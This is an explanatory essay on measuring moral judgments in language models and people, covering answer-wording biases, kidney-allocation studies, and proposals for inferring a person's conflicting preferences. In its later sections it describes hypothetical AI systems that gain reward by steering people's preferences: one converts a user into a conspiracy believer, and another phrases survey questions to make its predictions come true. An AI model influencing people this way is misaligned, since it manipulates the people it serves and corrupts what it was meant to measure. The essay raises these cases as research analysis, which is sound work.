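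To find out where these biases came from, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only learned to predict text, one had further training as a chatbot, and one, Centaur, had further training on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases. Maier told Dolan that the developers' efforts to make the chatbot behave well had caused the biases.

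Because the comparison covers only one family of models and chatbot training has several stages, it can't identify which stage was responsible. A lack of bias also doesn't establish good judgement, since a model that answered at random would also show no bias. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make a similar point in the title of their paper, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

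### What a paired question can miss

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models for the preference for inaction, most of them small or from earlier generations. In one of their 218 pairs of questions, a friend can kill an injured deer to end its suffering. The friend will do it only if told to in the first version, and will do it unless stopped in the second. Answering "no" to both questions means doing nothing each time, so the deer keeps suffering in the first version and dies in the second. The share of pairs with two "no" answers ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B.

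These rates, which average 30%, come from deliberately hard cases; the average in a random sample from the full pool was 17%. Gemini 2.0 Flash also said "yes" to both questions in 23% of pairs, the highest rate of any model, so it had partly replaced one bias with another. Because "no" means inaction in every question, the results could reflect either a preference for inaction or a preference for the word "no".

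Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tried to separate such influences in ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. A yes-or-no answer combines a word, a position on the page and a verdict on what the question proposes. Huang varied whether the question asked about approving or opposing an act, which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or had neutral labels such as A and B. The basic measure is:

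lean towards "yes" = p(yes) − p(no)

Here p(yes) is the chance that the model favours the act when "yes" means favouring it, and p(no) is the same chance when "no" means favouring it. A model with a consistent view scores 0, and one that always says "no" scores −1. The last column of the table shows, on the same scale, how much the model leans towards agreeing with whatever the question proposes when the labels are A and B.

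| Model | Lean towards "yes" | Lean towards agreeing, with A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, most reasoning tested | −0.09 | +0.22 |

Sonnet 4.5 favoured the word "no" and the option printed last, and its bias almost disappeared with neutral labels. GPT-5.6-Luna would pass an ordinary test with paired questions, but with neutral labels it had a clear bias towards agreeing. In the yes-or-no version, a bias towards the word "no" presumably cancelled this out. Letting the model reason first halved the hidden bias, but the paired test did not detect the improvement.

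Claude Opus 5, one of the newest models in the study, had only small biases at its highest reasoning setting. But a model can also look steady because it finds the cases easy. Huang describes the effect of a frame with this formula:

chance of favouring the act = 1 / (1 + exp(−(stance ± shift) / width))

The stance runs from −1 to 1, the shift is the influence of the frame, and the width is how gradually the model moves from one side to the other. Suppose the shift and the width are both 0.2. If the stance is 0, the two frames give chances of 73% and 27%. If the stance is 0.8, they give 99% and 95%. The model is equally susceptible to framing in both cases, but the visible framing effect shrinks from 46 percentage points to 4.

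GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, yet its answers hardly changed, which is good evidence that it was robust to these changes. Gemini 3 Flash also looked steady, but this is weaker evidence because it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. The data can't establish how susceptible Opus 5 was, because its answers switched so abruptly from one side to the other.

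Huang recommends letting a model answer in its own words and having a second model record which side the first took. Two recording models from different families agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and the recorded positions closely matched the models' ratings on numerical scales. This method removes the influence of the answer options, but the story's wording can still affect the judgement.

### Whose side of the story?

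*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested how changes to a story affect the moral verdicts of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Superficial rewording changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is no more than expected by chance, since 4 to 13% changed when the models received the same text again. Telling the same events from another point of view changed 24.3%.

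Training can reduce one framing effect and leave another almost unchanged. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the order of the options changed 14.3% of a model's verdicts on ambiguous cases before training on moral argument and 6.6% afterwards. But when the researchers presented a dispute from each person's side, the model sided with both narrators 45.3% of the time before training and 44.0% afterwards.

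The researchers also showed the untrained model four worked examples. Even arbitrary examples reduced the order effect to 4.3%, though the model still sided with both narrators 48.8% of the time. Carefully chosen examples reduced these figures to 2.1% and 26.8%. Testing only the order of the options would have made all three remedies look successful.

It is therefore hard to say whether models are steadier than people overall. Cheung and colleagues found models less steady than people when a question was reversed, but *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes the broader comparison as unsettled. Some earlier comparisons are also doubtful. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers could change when "Case 1" and "Case 2" were relabelled "(A)" and "(B)".

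### Different priorities, fewer doubts

A model that gave the same answers under every frame could still have different priorities from people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on pairs of patients from earlier human studies. Like most people, the models favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers when nothing else differed. They disagreed about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku even preferred patients with fewer of them.

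The differences grew when the models had to weigh one feature against another. In the eight-patient comparison from Freedman and colleagues' study, people generally gave age more weight than drinking, while many models did the reverse. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health. People also favoured younger patients, but could choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer.

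Some of these priorities depended on whether the models could see their earlier questions and answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking first when they could, and age first when each question came in a fresh conversation. In another test, with 14 pairs, shuffling the questions changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's preferred patient in 43% of pairs. The researchers also tried swapping the two patients' positions and removing the memory of earlier questions. None of the three changes altered Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences.

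Each model's answers also varied far less than the answers of different people. In those 14 pairs, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of answers from the eight models with published figures. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the undecided option, flipping a coin, more often than the other models, but still far less often than people did.

The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 choices by 132 people. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 58% of those people's later choices before training and 77% after. A simple decision tree trained on the same choices reached 78%, so the language model's general knowledge added nothing detectable. The trained models began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the flips people made.

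### A thousand answers from one model

In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in Switch. It answered "yes" 41.5% of the time and "no" 30.7%, and most of its other responses gave no clear answer. An early reasoning model, o1-mini, answered "yes" 99.2% of the time. These figures are not equivalent to a poll of 1,000 people or to a measure of how consistently one person answers.

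A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software then usually draws one at random. If every request has the same text and the model has no memory of earlier ones, only the random draw differs. More requests give a better estimate of the same probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. If a model answers with a single word and its scores for "yes" and "no" differ by some gap, then:

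chance of "yes" = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / temperature))

With a gap of 1, the model outputs "yes" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and almost always near 0. The developer can therefore make its answers look perfectly stable by lowering the temperature, without changing which answer it favours. The effect is more complicated when a model writes out its reasoning first, because temperature also affects every word of the reasoning.

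Changes in a person's answers from week to week are some evidence of how settled their view is. Repeating one prompt to a model doesn't provide the same evidence, because the variation in its answers reflects only how evenly the model's probabilities are split between the possible answers to that prompt.

Repeated answers from one model can't represent a population, because they share whatever biases it has. Huang's 1.35 million requests make the estimates for each dilemma precise, but he treats the dilemmas as the sample when calculating his error margins, and there are at most 18 of them.

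The kidney comparison acknowledges that a model is not a population. It tested whether repeated use of one system would produce the same mix of decisions as people do, which is a sensible question about that system. But even a perfect match wouldn't show that the model could represent particular people, because a model that chooses Patient A at random 70% of the time can match a group in which 70% of people always choose Patient A and the rest never do. In the same study, models shown examples of one person's choices failed to recover that person's preferences.

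Some researchers ask a model to answer in the role of many invented people, which could at least produce more varied answers. However, Schröder and colleagues, whom the kidney researchers cite, found that small changes to the prompt could substantially alter answers even from models trained to imitate human judgements.

### Using simulated respondents to choose questions

A more modest use of simulated respondents is to choose which wordings to test on people, which doesn't require their answers to match people's. Suppose a researcher has 20 ways to describe a kidney case and wants to know which ones change the answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two wordings, a study needs about 390 people for each, or 7,800 for all 20. If the researcher could identify the five wordings most likely to matter from a model's answers, testing those would take fewer than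 2,000 people.

The model will make two kinds of mistakes. It may flag wordings that make no difference to people, which wastes some participants' time. A chatbot with a strong bias toward answering "no" would probably do this whenever a question was reversed. The model may also miss a wording that does influence people, which is worse because the researcher would then treat that wording as safe without testing it.

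Using several models from different developers would help with biases peculiar to one model. Cheung and colleagues' results suggest including a model without chatbot training. Simulating order effects requires putting both cases in the same conversation, because a model that sees only Footbridge can't be influenced by Switch. Famous cases are a poor test of the method, because a model may simply reproduce human results that were in its training data.

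The researcher should also test a few randomly chosen wordings that the models did not flag. If people respond to these wordings as strongly as to the flagged ones, the simulation has not helped choose the questions.

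## When a person's answers conflict, which should count?

Nora is an imaginary volunteer in a kidney study like the one that Keswani and colleagues ran. In each of five sessions over two weeks, she sees the same two patients. Patient A has two young children and would gain 10 years of life from a transplant. Patient B has no dependents and would gain 20. Nora chooses A in the first three sessions and B in the last two. Better measurement won't remove this conflict, because the wording never changed, she passed every attention check, and the patients' positions on the screen varied at random.

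Keswani and colleagues ask whether, when a person's preference changes, an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, some combination or neither. They think the answer depends on why the person changed, which a record of choices doesn't show.

### Five ways to settle Nora's choice

If Nora's first reaction counts, Patient A gets the kidney. She gave that answer before the study could tire her, bore her or change how she thinks about patients. But she may have noticed the children only because they were the most vivid detail, and she may not have considered until later what ten extra years of life would mean. The best defense of first answers is that later thoughts aren't always better, since instructions to reflect did not make people less sensitive to order or wording. This weakens the case for later answers but doesn't show that first ones are right.

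If Nora's latest answer counts, Patient B gets it. We normally let people change their minds, and someone who rewrites their will expects the new version to replace the old one. Keswani and colleagues expect people to lose trust in a system that misses legitimate changes of mind. But people sign a new will in front of witnesses, which shows that they meant to replace the old one. Nora only clicked on a screen, which doesn't show that she meant to change her answer. She may have stopped reading the line about children.

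Her average answer depends on what one averages. Her choices favour A by three to two. But A comes out ahead only if each child counts for more than 5 extra years of life, because two children have to make up for a 10-year gap. Suppose that Nora counted each child as 6 years in the first three sessions and as 3 years in the last two:

average weight of a child = (3 × 6 + 2 × 3) / 5 = 4.8 years

This is just under 5, so averaging her weights gives the kidney to B. Averaging makes sense if Nora's answers varied at random around a fixed view. If she first thought that children should matter a great deal and then decided that this was unfair to childless patients, the average is a compromise she never held. One can still defend it as a hedge, because it is less than 2 years from either of her weights.

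A researcher could also show Nora both answers and ask which one she stands by. She might say that she had forgotten about the children, or that she had come to think it wrong to favour parents. For people who weigh many features in every session, Keswani and colleagues similarly suggest that the system could follow their current preferences while pointing out their inconsistencies. But Nora's reply is a sixth answer, to a question with its own wording and order. She may pick whichever choice is easier to defend. A commenter on the forum post *One-step hypothetical preferences* worries that people may answer an unfamiliar question at random and later rationalise the answer. Researchers can partly check for this by varying which earlier choice they show first and asking again a week later. Nora also now knows that her answers conflict, which she didn't know during the sessions, and this knowledge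 informs her reply.

Finally, the system could record no answer and use a default, such as flipping a coin or choosing the patient who has waited longer. The default would then decide who gets the kidney, ignoring whatever Nora's choices did reveal. But the people responsible for the system can choose a default openly and in advance, whereas a guess about her values would be hidden in the model's weights.

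Asking Nora to choose between her own answers is the only one of these methods that gathers new evidence about why she changed. That is a good reason to try it first and use a default only if her reply is no more stable than her choices.

### Revising cases and principles together

Philosophers have a more thorough version of this, called reflective equilibrium. John Rawls made it famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Norman Daniels developed it further. The person works back and forth between judgements about cases and general principles, and may revise either:

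1. They set aside judgements they made when they were upset, hurried or misinformed. Rawls called the rest considered judgements, which Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, describes as those made "under idealized circumstances and without errors".
2. They look for principles that would explain these judgements.
3. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, they revise whichever seems less credible. Once the two fit together, they have reached a narrow reflective equilibrium.
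4. They then consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and their other beliefs, for example about what hospitals are for. If all of this fits together, the equilibrium is wide.
5. They stop when they are no longer inclined to revise anything, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the end point.

Critics object that the result may depend on the person's initial views and which cases they consider first. Suppose Nora finds it plausible that Patient A should get the kidney, that hospitals shouldn't favour people for having children, and that when two patients are otherwise equal, the one who would gain more years should come first. A's only advantage is having children, so these three claims can't all be right.

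If Nora starts from the case, she will look for a principle that explains it, and may conclude that a child's need for a parent counts. She then has a reason to make exceptions to the rule against favouring parents. If she starts from the rule, perhaps after reading about unfair treatment of childless people, she may dismiss her reaction to Patient A as sentimental. Either way, she ends up with coherent views that she isn't inclined to revise. In one experiment, the order of cases seemed to change which principle philosophers endorsed, though a later study did not reproduce this.

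Defenders can answer that a wide equilibrium requires Nora to consider the case for the other starting point too. She could also go through the procedure twice, from opposite starting points, and see whether she reaches the same view. If she doesn't, defenders can reply that reflective equilibrium describes when people are justified in holding a view and doesn't guarantee that the view is true. This position is reasonable in moral philosophy but less helpful to someone modeling what Nora values, because the choice of her first case may determine the result.

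### What people would want if they knew more

Few survey respondents will ever work through their moral views in this way, but an AI system might predict what they would conclude if they did. The best-known proposal of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but his "volition" is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

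Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to all of humanity. It is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. A powerful AI would act on these predicted wishes where they strongly agree. Yudkowsky describes three things that make a prediction less trustworthy:

- Spread is how unpredictable the person's wish is. If Nora's thinking could easily lead her to either patient, the spread is high.
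- Muddle is self-contradiction. Nora's wish is muddled if she would regret giving the kidney to A and would equally regret giving it to B.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now. If Nora chose B only because she misread a number, and would choose A as soon as someone pointed this out, the distance is short.

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, when what a person would want is too unpredictable ("spread") and too contradictory ("muddle"), the system should leave the question open rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend its work or shut down. Yudkowsky would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

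The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems: such a system would be very hard to build, and people's values might not converge. It adds that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. A further problem is that some of the conditions are harder to check than others. Anyone can open box B and find the diamond, but Nora may wish to be both more compassionate towards children and more impartial between patients, and those wishes would lead her to choose different patients.

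Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating people's wishes in the way they would want them extrapolated. But how Nora would want hers extrapolated may also change with the wording. The rule against guessing is a better safeguard, although in her case it only returns us to the default. Yudkowsky's recommendation for one person helping another is much more modest. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept Fred's view.

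### Building a value from many short answers

Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone values, has a research agenda for piecing together a person's preferences. It starts with comparisons people make in their minds between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. A system would estimate how strong each of these partial preferences is, group similar ones, extend them to new situations and add them up. The result would be a utility function, which gives every outcome a score for that person at that time. The system would also consider what people want their preferences to be like, so if someone wants to be less biased, it would give less weight to the preferences they would regard as biases.

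The system would find these pieces through one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions that make someone consider a new issue without changing them much. *One-step hypothetical preferences*, one of Armstrong's posts on the agenda, suggests the trolley problem and the repugnant conclusion as examples. To keep earlier questions from shaping the answer, the system would estimate how the person would respond if each question were the first they had heard in, say, a week. Armstrong expects the answers to sometimes contradict each other, depending on phrasing and timing, but thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative.

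In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines asking someone many times what they would pay for a small violin. The average answer is about 5.5, but answers vary with the time of day and with whether the question includes the accurate description "handmade". Invented numbers with the same average could be four morning answers of 4, four midday answers of 6 and two evening answers of 7.5. Weighting each time of day equally raises the average to about 5.8. The system could also treat the person's evening self as the most representative, or treat the effect of "handmade" as a passing warm feeling rather than a real preference.

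These decisions determine the price, and the answers alone aren't enough to make them. Armstrong would look to the person's wider preferences. If they don't want a flattering word to affect what they pay, the system should discount the word's effect. He accepts that this constructs a set of values rather than discovering one, and hopes that any sensible method would at least avoid disasters. That hope doesn't help in Nora's case, because raising the weight of a child from 4.8 to 5.1 years would give the kidney to the other patient.

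Armstrong thinks that a real system could ask only one or two questions about the violin before the person's attitude to it changed and spoiled further answers. A commenter asks why the later answers should be the spoiled ones, since we usually trust an opinion more after longer thought. To make up for having so few answers, Armstrong proposes learning general patterns, such as higher prices in the evening, from many different objects and using them to correct a single answer. He also expects that people will often disagree when a machine tells them what they really prefer, and suggests involving them in the process.

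### When the system influences the answer

A system that talks to Nora every day may cause some of the changes it records in her values. *Models of preferences in distant situations*, another post in the same series, describes the resulting dilemma. A system can rely on what someone would want once they were in a future situation, but its own actions may influence that. Or it can rely on what they want now, which may be wrong for that situation.

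Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this mathematically. In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. As he is now, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them once turns him into a believer, who rates each further showing at +100. If each showing counts as Bob rates it at the time, *n* showings in a row are worth:

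total = −100 + 100 × (n − 1) = 100 × (n − 2)

Leaving Bob alone is worth 0, so with three or more showings the system does better by converting him. Other rules give different results.

| Whose rating counts | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone |
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if it has at least three steps |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him even if it has only one step |
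| Every version of Bob that could come about | Leaves him alone |

Counting only the first rating seems safest here, but it fails if Bob starts out as a believer. The system would then keep him a believer and convert him back if he ever recovered. Relying on the first rating can also lead to misery. In another example, adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that follows his initial wish would push him into it and keep him there.

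The ratings alone don't show which changes in preferences are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. Suppose Bob dreads his first swimming lesson and then comes to love swimming. The ratings could be the same, yet most of us would be glad that someone had pushed him to go. They compare eight rules, including one that treats a single set of preferences as the correct one, as coherent extrapolated volition does. Each rule either allows influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical.

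The last row of the table is based on one of Carroll and colleagues' own proposals. The system may act only if every version of the person that could come about rates the result at least as highly as the system doing nothing. The strongest objection is that this gives each possible self a veto. A version of a patient that endorses unhealthy habits of thought could block therapy that all the others would welcome. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule may be too restrictive, but they reply that people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count when someone changes, so AI systems might also achieve acceptable trade-offs without an ideal rule.

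Surveys also risk influencing people's answers. If designers reward a system for predicting Nora's final answers, it may do best by asking questions that lead her to a simple rule, such as always choosing the patient with more years to gain. Its predictions would then be excellent, partly because its questions had changed what it was meant to measure.

### Asking what mattered in the choice

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) argues that averaging people's values discards what they have learned and the contexts in which each value applies. It proposes instead asking people what they pay attention to when they choose, and keeping the considerations that matter for their own sake. For example, if you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, you need it to be open, but only as a means, whereas wanting it to be quiet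 enough for a real conversation reflects something you value.

In their study, GPT-4 interviewed 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation, about how a chatbot should respond to one of three contentious questions. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and someone asking about the weapons used in the January 6 riot. The model summarised what each participant cared about on a "values card", which the participant could edit. Participants then read short stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a character moves from one value to another, and said whether the character had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers recorded the second value as wiser than the first in that context. They call the resulting network a moral graph.

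The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants arrived at a card. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest. The graph contained 85 values and 100 links. The researchers left about 4% of conflicts unresolved.

The same kind of interview might help Nora. She may say that she first focused on whether children would lose a parent, and later on how much life the kidney could give. These concerns are compatible, and she might accept a broader value that combines them, such as protecting children who have nobody else to look after them and otherwise giving the kidney to whoever would gain most from it. Her choice would then depend on whether Patient A's children have another parent, a detail the survey didn't include.

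The main weakness is that GPT-4 conducted the interviews and wrote both the cards and the stories. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is susceptible to the model's biases. They also designed the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have approved of a change because its story was well told. The researchers can reply that participants could answer "no" or "not sure", and that the graph contained only one small cycle, in which the "wiser" links lead back to where they began. But there would also be few cycles if GPT-4 consistently wrote its stories in one direction. A better test would be to show other participants the reverse story and see whether they approve of that too.

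The satisfaction figures also don't show whether a second interview would produce the same card. When participants chose which values would be wise to apply to their own question, they selected 38.2% of the cards written for that question and 38.3% of those written for the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise, but participants may just have chosen whatever sounded wise.

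### Is there always a value to find?

All of these methods could fail because Nora's values don't determine an answer. She may be sure that children and years of life both matter, but have no exact rate for trading one against the other. Her values might rule out counting a child as worth less than 3 years of life or more than 6, without picking a number in between. This is a stronger claim than saying that she constructs her preference while answering, because it implies that she could construct more than one preference that fits her values equally well.

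Even so, many cases would have a definite answer. In the next table, Patient A always has two children and Patient B has none.

| Extra years B would gain | A wins if each child counts for more than | Result when a child may count for 3 to 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 years | A |
| 10 | 5 years | Open |
| 11 | 5.5 years | Open |
| 20 | 10 years | B |

The table also suggests a way to tell an open question from a tie. If Nora says that the patients in the 10-year case have equally good claims, a researcher can give B one more year. If the claims were exactly tied, the extra year should lead her to favor B. If she still can't choose, her values may leave the question open, unless she is just ignoring a small difference.

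A person could give the same mixed answers whether a value doesn't exist or nobody has found it yet, so a designer who assumes that there is nothing to find may give up too early. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) offers a reason to keep looking, since some of a person's priorities may be inactive when they answer a particular question. But if Nora has an undiscovered exchange rate, better information, a clearer description and time to think should eventually narrow the range of her answers. If she has had all three and still moves between 3 and 6 years, it becomes more plausible that she has no exact rate.

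The limits of 3 and 6 may be no more precise than the rate, and they may shift with the wording. A cautious designer can set them further apart, though this leaves more cases open. In those cases, giving the kidney to either A or B is consistent with Nora's answers. The system's designers would have to defend the choice on other grounds, because they couldn't truthfully say it was what she valued.
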